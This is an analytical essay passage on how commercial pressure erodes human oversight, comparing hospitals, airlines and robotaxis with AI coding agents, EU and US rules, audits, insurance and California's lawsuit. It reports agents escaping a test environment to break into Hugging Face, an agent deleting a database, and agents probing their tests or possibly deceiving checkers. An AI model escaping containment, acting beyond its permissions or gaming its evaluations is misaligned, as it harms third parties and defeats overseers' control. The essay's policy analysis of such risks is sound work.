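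The opposing view is that a company depends on people who care whether it keeps its word. Both companies have accepted delays that no agreement required, whereas the example treats the developer as caring only about money. Researchers are scarce and can leave, and Siddiqui reported that resignations and public warnings from former researchers came before Altman's talk of a joint pause. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) credits Anthropic with sometimes making substantial sacrifices and with a relatively strong safety culture, though he considers that culture inadequate.

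The cost of the delays is difficult to estimate. OpenAI was short of computing capacity in September, so it could have used the machines freed by its training pause to serve customers. Anthropic's six-week delay was probably expensive, but outsiders cannot tell whether the company needed six weeks or six months.

Staff seem to restrain AI developers more effectively than the public or customers do, because staff know about unreleased models and can object before a release. The public can react only to what it learns, often months later. Customers have so far resisted little. Less than two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, demand for the company's subscriptions exceeded what it could supply.

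## What restrained the pressure, and which restraints exist for AI agents

In every case so far, someone could save money, fill a staffing gap or move faster by reducing supervision. The cases differ more in who could stop them from doing so.

| Case | Source of pressure | What happened to the gate | Harm shown | What pushed back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents at night in New York | Cheap resident labour | No rule until 1989, then nine years without enforcement | Two well-documented deaths, but trials of extra supervision found little benefit | Publicity, surprise inspections, closure of a profitable programme |
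| Airline co-pilots | Pilot shortage | Held at 1,500 hours | 50 deaths before the rule, none clearly due to too few hours | Statute, pilots' union, victims' families |
| Navy ships in Japan | More missions than certified crews | Waivers became routine | 17 deaths, only partly linked to lapsed certificates | Congress's auditors, accident investigators |
| Physician associates in England | Gaps in medical rotas | Doctors' gates did not apply to them | Several deaths, weak studies | Families, doctors' union, a government review |
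| Self-driving cars | Safety drivers' wages, launch dates | Uber cut its second operator, while California required permits | One death in Tempe, one serious injury in San Francisco | Suspended permits |
| Coding agents | Time lost to permission prompts | Users approved out of habit, then an automatic checker took over | A deleted database, disputed outages | Sandboxes, some employers' own rules |
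| AI developers | Sales and rivals | Developers rewrote their own policies but also delayed some models | The break-in at Hugging Face | Staff, outside reviewers, a state lawsuit |

The restraints that worked best let an outsider withhold something the employer needed, such as a co-pilot's certificate or access to California's freeways. The weakest restraints left the decision to the organisation that wanted the extra staff, ships or sales. Most of these cases became known because something went wrong, so they cannot show how often each restraint works, but they do suggest what to look for with AI agents.

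### The EU's duty of human oversight

Congress had written the 1,500-hour requirement into law, so the FAA could not drop it on its own when airlines ran short of pilots. The closest equivalent for AI is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act. It covers only systems the Act classifies as high-risk, and requires providers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively.

The duty does not apply yet. It was due to start on 2 August 2026 for the first group of systems, but six days earlier a regulation came into force that postponed it:

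| High-risk systems | Examples | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those used for purposes listed in the Act | Hiring, education, credit, law enforcement, critical infrastructure | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Those built into regulated products | Toys, medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) says lawmakers postponed the original date because the technical standards companies would use to show compliance and the national authorities that would check it were both late. It also says keeping that date would have raised costs too much. According to the law firm Cooley, both companies and member states had complained about the pace.

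These are respectable reasons, since a company can hardly prove that it meets an unfinished standard. But delaying a rule before it takes effect is also easier than repealing it afterward. When the airlines attacked the 1,500-hour rule, the union could point to years of safe flying under it, even if that record was weaker evidence than it looked. Article 14 has not taken effect, so no one can point to a person it has protected.

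The new dates also give companies a reason to launch early. If a provider lawfully puts one unit of a system on the market before the deadline, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the high-risk requirements. The exemption ends when the provider significantly changes the design. Most AI systems change often, so few will keep the exemption for long, but some companies may delay an improvement to avoid losing it.

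The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text as it now stands. The provider must enable the people assigned to oversee a system to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
- stay aware that people tend to rely too much on automatic output
- interpret its output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse that output
- stop it safely.

Oversight must also match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which people use it. The only number in Article 14 applies to remote biometric systems, such as face recognition in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for police and border control.

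The list sets no minimum catch rate and no maximum span of supervision. A system with a clear display, a warning about over-reliance and a stop button could satisfy most of it, even if the person watching stopped only about one dangerous command in seven, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did. A strict regulator could still ask for evidence that oversight is effective. The unfinished standards could define what evidence counts, and they will probably matter more than the wording of the article.

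Most coding agents fall outside Article 14, which applies only to high-risk systems. An agent that ranks job applicants or works as a safety component of a power grid is high-risk, but one that writes software for an online shop is not. Article 14 would therefore not have prevented Anthropic from making auto mode the default, even if it had applied on time. The Act's separate rules for general-purpose AI models, in force since August 2025, do not require a person to approve an agent's commands.

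The same regulation also weakened companies' duty to train staff who work with AI. Companies previously had to take measures to ensure that these staff knew enough about it. Now they must support staff in developing that knowledge, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. This matters for oversight because a supervisor who does not understand a system will catch few of its errors. England's health service made a similar mistake when it expected doctors to supervise physician associates without training the doctors to do so.

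Once the high-risk rules apply, a company that breaks them can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, compared with New York's $50,000 limit for hospitals. Small firms face lower limits.

### Auditors under the White House Accord

The United States has no federal counterpart to Article 14. It has the White House Accord, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed on 29 September 2026. The Accord contained four commitments and no dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out the dates that the White House published in December:

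| By | What each company should have done |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models, signed up an outside auditor, and published a plan and schedule for technical safeguards |
| End of January 2027 | Adopted its own minimum standards for those safeguards and, as an aim rather than a firm promise, had an independent board committee meet to check compliance |

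The commitments are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract. Its own minimum standards are not due until a month later, so an auditor who started at once might have little to audit against.

The Accord also leaves the choice of auditor to the company. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the Accord does not define who is qualified, what counts as independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would gain from rules that favour accredited firms, but her objection is sound. A firm that helped design a developer's controls could later audit them, and a developer could define the audit so narrowly that it leaves out the main risks.

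Other critics go further. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

In New York, the state chose the hospital inspectors and could fine hospitals that broke the rules, but under the Accord, the company hires the auditor and can presumably decline to hire it again. Financial auditing has the same conflict of interest. In 2002, after Enron collapsed, Congress created a public board to inspect the auditors of listed companies, but AI auditors have no such board.

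A private body can have power if something valuable depends on its approval, as with the council that accredits American residency programmes. So far, a developer that receives a bad AI audit faces no automatic penalty and can go on training and selling its models, although its board would find the report awkward to ignore and a court might later see it.

Auditors may also lack the tools for the work. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko describes AI systems as evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. A poor test can give false reassurance, as the Navy's navigation test did before the 2017 accidents.

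The administration has asked for audits, and in October its AI task force also told developers to report incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Reporting would help, since much of the resistance to premature entrustment in the professions began when outsiders learned how bad things were. But the audits and reports apply only to developers, not to a company that buys an agent and runs it with every check turned off.

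### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes an attack of about two and a half days by hundreds of agents. It alleges that OpenAI:

- removed safeguards from its models while experimenting with them, in a test environment that the agents could escape
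- ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the attack, that agents had already got out and were misusing other organisations' computers
- broke its own internal policies while assuring the public that it tested under strict control
- gave investigators little beyond public material and redacted messages when they demanded records.

According to the complaint, OpenAI has told the attorney general's office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by mid-October. The two figures may not count the same kind of event, but the gap suggests that a subpoena can reveal more than voluntary disclosure.

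Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the state wants a judge to order changes in how OpenAI works, make the company give up profits from the practices at issue, and impose civil penalties. The state is relying on two California laws, which require it to prove different things.

One is the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. To win on deception, the state has to show that OpenAI's statements about its safeguards were likely to mislead the public, but not that OpenAI meant to mislead anyone or that a particular customer relied on the statements. The outcome will depend largely on how specific OpenAI's promises were and what its internal records show. A claim of constant monitoring is much easier to check than a general assurance that a company takes safety seriously,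 which is hard to prove false.

The other is the law of public nuisance. The state must show that OpenAI's conduct interfered substantially and unreasonably with a right the public shares, affected a considerable number of people, and was a substantial cause of the harm. This looks harder, because the direct victim in July was one company. Bonta answers that anyone with a computer connected to the internet is exposed to the next escape. OpenAI can reply that a risk is not yet an interference, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards, so there is nothing left for a court to stop.

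OpenAI is less able to argue that nobody could have expected the attack because, as the complaint notes, it has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. Unfortunately, a company that says less about its risks leaves less evidence that it foresaw them. OpenAI also cannot easily blame the agents, because a California law in force since January 2026 stops a company that developed or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

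OpenAI has publicly replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. A similar defence helped New York Hospital in 1995, when the jury in the Zion case found that its supervision of young doctors did not depart from accepted practice. American courts do not have to accept this defence. In 1932 Judge Learned Hand held the owners of two tugboats liable for not carrying working radios, although few tugs did. He wrote that a whole trade may have lagged behind in adopting a precaution. That was a negligence case, so it would guide but not bind a judge in the OpenAI case.

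The Unfair Competition Law allows a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation, so the total depends on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted each of 80 losses of control, the maximum would be $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The maximum would rise to $2.5 billion if the court instead counted each misled customer and there were, hypothetically, a million of them. An order restricting how OpenAI tests its models could cost the company more than either penalty, much as the suspension of transplants cost Mount Sinai more than its fines.

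### Who pays when a customer's agent does damage

The California case concerns agents in a developer's own tests. When a customer's agent deletes a database, who pays usually depends first on the contract between the customer and the developer. Software contracts commonly cap the seller's liability, often at about the fees paid over the past year.

Suppose a company pays $2,400 a year for an agent under a contract with such a cap, and the agent destroys records worth $1 million. The developer pays at most 0.24% of the loss and the customer bears the rest. In the model from the first section, the developer's share *f* is at most 0.0024, whereas hospitals bore about 0.3 of the cost of the injuries they negligently caused. The developer has the most control over the catch rate *c*, because it designs the checks and chooses the default settings, but it has little legal reason to improve it. It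 does have other reasons. Terrible publicity, rather than legal liability, led Replit to change its product within days of the Lemkin incident.

A company that buys an AI agent is in a better position than a hospital's patients. It chooses the agent's permissions and bears nearly all of the loss when the agent damages the company's systems, so it has strong reason to supervise the agent properly. It has less reason when the damage falls on others, such as customers whose private records the agent publishes. They can sue the company, but in a negligence case they must show that it was careless, and a company that used the developer's default settings will argue that it did what most companies do.

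At least one tribunal has rejected the idea that an AI system is responsible for itself. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 Canadian case, a chatbot had given a passenger wrong information on refunds, and the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to pay, but the sum was only about C$800, and the tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts.

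New European Union product liability rules are due to apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. They treat software as a product, so an injured person will have to prove only that the product was defective and caused the damage, not that the developer was negligent. The rules cover injuries, damaged property and destroyed data, but not data used for professional purposes, so they would help someone whose agent erased family photographs more than they would have helped Lemkin.

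### Insurers and exclusions

An insurer can restrain an employer by charging more for risky practices or refusing to pay unless the employer takes certain precautions. Malpractice insurers have done little to restrain hospitals this way, since they hardly adjust premiums to a policyholder's record. Many insurers have so far preferred to exclude AI risks from their policies.

Most American business liability policies use standard wording from the Insurance Services Office, part of the data company Verisk. In January 2026 the office introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI. Insurers had asked for them, according to the Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. One clause, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" (which includes libel) arising out of generative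 AI (Carrier Management, 2026). By July more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use the clauses. A lawyer who defends companies told Insurance Journal that insurers were "moving very quickly to limit this exposure" (*Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, 2026).

The exclusions matter less for coding agents than they appear to. Standard general liability policies do not treat electronic data as property that can be damaged, so most would not have paid for a deleted database anyway. Companies buy other policies for such losses. Jones Day (2026), a law firm that advises policyholders, thinks cyber, property and professional liability policies may still cover various losses involving AI. It also stresses that the new exclusion is optional, though insurers rely heavily on the standard forms.

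In the model, an exclusion raises the employer's share of the loss, because the employer can no longer pass the cost to an insurer. That should make it supervise more carefully. But a small company cannot lose more than it has. If it owns $500,000 and its agent causes $5 million of damage to others, it bears at most 10% of the loss, and without insurance the victims are not paid for the rest. Under an exclusion, the company also gets no advice from an insurer about which precautions work.

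Accurate insurance prices would restrain the pressure. Suppose a company's agents issue a million risky commands a year, and that one in 10,000 is dangerous and would cause a loss of $20,000, as in the earlier example. The expected loss without any checks is $2 million. Approval by people as inattentive as Anthropic's testers would reduce it to about $1.73 million, and the automatic checker would reduce it to $220,000. An insurer that knew this would charge a company that relied on habitual approval about $1.5 million more a year than one that used the checker, and the first company would soon change its settings. No insurer yet has nearly enough claims data to set such prices, partly because agents change so fast.

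Cyber insurance began in a similar way. According to the law firm Fenwick, older policies neither mentioned nor excluded cyber losses, and insurers then introduced exclusions before selling separate cyber policies. Fenwick sees AI following a similar path, with exclusions currently more common than explicit cover. Cyber insurers eventually began to ask applicants about precautions such as two-step login, and to refuse some who lacked them.

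Such conditions are beginning to appear for agents. Desai describes a joint offering from the American accountants' institute and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) that combines an ordinary security audit with AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents that requires technical tests and quarterly retesting. Retesting is an advantage over a certificate that lasts for years, though a developer can replace the underlying model more than once in a quarter. If insurers make cover depend on such a certificate, it will become a gate that someone other than the developer controls.

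### Unions and victims' families

The pilots' union defended the 1,500-hour rule partly because its members gained from the scarcity of pilots. No comparable group stands to gain from keeping people in charge of coding agents. Few programmers belong to unions, and those who use agents often loosen the approval settings themselves. Programmers' pay does not depend on approving commands, and most find the task tedious. Approval rules might protect some jobs, but those jobs would be unattractive and easy to automate.

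Self-driving lorries are closer to the airline case. The Teamsters, the union that represents many American lorry drivers, backed two bills in California that would have required a trained person in heavy self-driving vehicles. The state legislature passed one in 2023 and the other in 2024, but the governor vetoed both. Like the pilots, the union wanted to protect both safety and its members' jobs. Its task was harder because it was asking for a new requirement, while the pilots were defending an existing one.

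Resident doctors in England and staff at AI developers are a different kind of organised worker because they see problems from inside. Developers' employees have some influence because their employers need them, but they have no formal power over a release. An employee who leaves in protest also loses access to the information that made the protest effective.

Victims of agents have not organised as the Colgan families did. The Colgan crash killed fifty people near Buffalo, and their relatives had a single cause and a clear demand. The harm from agents so far consists mostly of lost data, interrupted services and intrusions into organisations' computers. The victims include companies that sell AI products themselves, such as Hugging Face, and these are unlikely to lobby senators as the families did.

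Families have influenced the law on other AI products. Parents whose teenage children died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots testified to the US Senate in September 2025, and California passed a law on companion chatbots the following month. It would be a terrible way to acquire a restraint, but if an agent's mistake killed people, their relatives might press for one, as bereaved families did in American aviation and New York's hospitals.

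### Customers with stricter settings

Medicare changed attending physicians' behaviour by refusing to pay for procedures they had not attended. Large customers could similarly buy AI agents only from developers with certain safeguards, or require their own suppliers to restrict what agents can access. Many big customers already refuse to sign contracts with software companies that have not had a security audit, though no general law requires one.

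Some employers set stricter rules than the defaults, such as Amazon's temporary requirement of two reviews for its most critical systems. Anthropic lets administrators turn auto mode off for a whole organisation. Such restrictions are most useful when staff cannot override them, because engineers who can bypass the checks do so when they are tired.

Companies have the most reason to be strict when they bear the full consequences of a mistake or answer to their own regulator, as banks and hospitals do. They will protect their own systems and, to some extent, their clients', but they will do much less for anyone else. A developer can satisfy them by offering a strict mode while everyone else uses a looser one. Medicare had more influence because it was too large for most hospitals to do without. A government that buys AI agents for its own offices could have similar influence if it attached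 conditions to the contracts.

### How agents differ from trainees

Higher pay probably helped attract more people to flying. It can also attract more people to supervise AI agents, but the number of agents can grow much faster than the number of people.

With the earlier made-up figures of 20 prompts an hour and 15 seconds for each answer, an agent takes up five minutes of human attention per hour. One person who did nothing else could answer the prompts of 12 agents, and a million agents working at once would need about 83,000 people on duty. In OpenAI's illustration, its reviewing agent reduced 720 questions to three. At that rate, a million agents would need only about 350 people, each responsible for nearly 2,900 agents, compared with about 43 cars for each of Waymo's remote assistants. No pay rise could have freed pilots' time on that scale. But the 350 people would see only the questions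 the reviewing agent passed on to them.

Automatic checks therefore weaken the comparison with the professions and make the outlook for AI agents more hopeful. A hospital that cannot afford an attending at night has to accept less supervision, but a company that cannot afford human approval can use an automatic checker, which may catch more than a person would. The earlier evidence supports this for obviously dangerous commands. There is much less evidence for subtle mistakes, and none that covers a capable agent that tries to deceive the checker.

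A wrong decision has much worse consequences at scale. When Colgan hired a weak pilot, it added only one to its crews, but a developer that releases a model can have a million copies at work within a day, all with the same weaknesses. A resident who makes a hundred decisions a day would make a one-in-a-million mistake about once in 27 years, while a million agents that each take a thousand actions a day would make it a thousand times a day.

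The same scale makes testing easier. If a candidate makes no dangerous mistakes in *n* independent trials, the true rate is probably below about 3/n (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a dangerous mistake. A resident would need 300 days with real patients, but a thousand agents in copies of a real system could finish within an hour and harm nobody. Republic Airways could not have collected evidence about its co-pilots that quickly.

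Such tests have two weaknesses. An agent may behave differently if it can recognise that it is being tested, and OpenAI's agents went to great lengths to find out how their test worked. The result also applies to only one version of the model. A pilot with 5,000 hours is the same person who flew the first thousand, but a new model is a new candidate. It still takes over its predecessor's permissions on the day of the update, although few employers would let a doctor inherit someone else's entrustment decisions.

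Agents can also leave a far better record than people do. The account of Libby Zion's last night depends partly on memories of telephone calls, but a company can log every command an agent runs. With full logs, an auditor could check years later whether anyone approved an action, as Medicare's auditors did with patients' charts, and a developer could measure its checker's catch rate on real work. Such logs remove one of the main excuses for not knowing how well supervision works.

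But logs help only if someone reads them. Uber had a camera in every car, and its supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. OpenAI told California that it learned of the July attack only days later, when Hugging Face informed it, although the agents had been running on OpenAI's own systems. The logs also belong to the company, and even a perfect record is of limited use to the public when the party under investigation decides who sees it, as the attorney general's complaint about redacted messages and recycled blog posts shows.

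Finally, a pilot or doctor who takes on work beyond their ability can lose a licence, an income and a reputation, none of which an agent has. Ten Cate's conditions for trust include humility, meaning that trainees know their limits and ask for help. Fear of losing a career is one reason people do so, although residents have also avoided calling attendings for fear of looking ignorant. A developer can train an agent to ask for help, and the agent has no pride to overcome, but the developer also has a commercial reason to train it to finish the task. Because the agent has no licence to lose, any penalty has to fall on the developer or the company that deployed it, and the previous sections on liability suggest that this penalty is often small.

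Doctors defended light supervision partly because residents learn by managing alone, a benefit that the model counted as *g*. This argument for early entrustment does not carry over to agents, since an agent normally gains nothing lasting from being left alone with a user's database. However, the person who hands over the work may learn less. A junior programmer who never has to find a fault may still be unable to recognise one when senior, which would leave fewer people competent to supervise agents.

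### Will competition remove human oversight anyway?

Several writers expect competition to remove human oversight regardless of what individual companies want. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that companies which hand more decisions to AI work faster and more cheaply, so they grow at the expense of those that wait for human approval. He expects the surviving companies to be those with the least oversight.

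The sums make the argument plausible. Anthropic reported that teams using auto mode produced about 25% more pull requests. If the mode caused the whole increase and the extra work were as valuable as the rest, a team of 100 engineers who cost $200,000 each would gain $5 million a year. Manual approval would then save the company money only if it prevented accidents costing more than that. Both assumptions are generous, but even a tenth of the gain would tempt most managers.

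*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit, David Duvenaud and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to whole institutions, arguing that companies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people to do the work. As AI takes over the work, that dependence weakens, and the institutions can drift away from what people want. The professional cases fit this rather well. A manager at Uber sent a warning before the Tempe crash, and staff at AI developers have objected to releases. A company whose agents do most of the work and most of the checking has fewer people who could notice a problem or refuse to go along with it.

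In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute this view. They argue that systems nobody can control are usually bad for business, and that regulation can strengthen the incentive to control them. Their example is self-driving cars, where Waymo did better than less careful rivals. The example is good, but it favours their argument because a car crash is visible, the company responsible is obvious, and California could suspend Cruise's permits within weeks of a crash. An agent that leaves a security hole in a thousand programs may do no visible harm for years, and by then nobody may know which agent wrote the code.

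Automatic checks can also act as a restraint. Competition may remove the person who clicks "approve" without removing effective supervision, and it can help spread a checker that costs little and catches more than the person did. This works as long as checking costs little compared with the accidents it prevents. A company under pressure could still weaken the checker to reduce false alarms, and users would be less likely to notice that than the removal of a person.

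Aviation is probably the strongest evidence that precautions can survive commercial pressure. American airlines have competed fiercely for decades and several have gone bankrupt, yet regional airlines still cannot hire a co-pilot with 300 hours. Competition removes precautions that each company is free to drop, but a rule that binds every competitor puts none of them at a disadvantage, and customers share the cost. The co-pilots' higher pay cost less than a dollar per passenger for each hour of flight.

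The rule worked for airlines because every flight within the United States needs a certified crew. But an AI developer can be based in one country and serve customers in another, and a company can download a model whose maker has made no commitments. Regulators could more easily control agents where they act than where developers build them. A banking regulator can forbid any agent from moving customers' money without a tested safeguard, whichever country the model comes from, just as California decides which cars may use its freeways.
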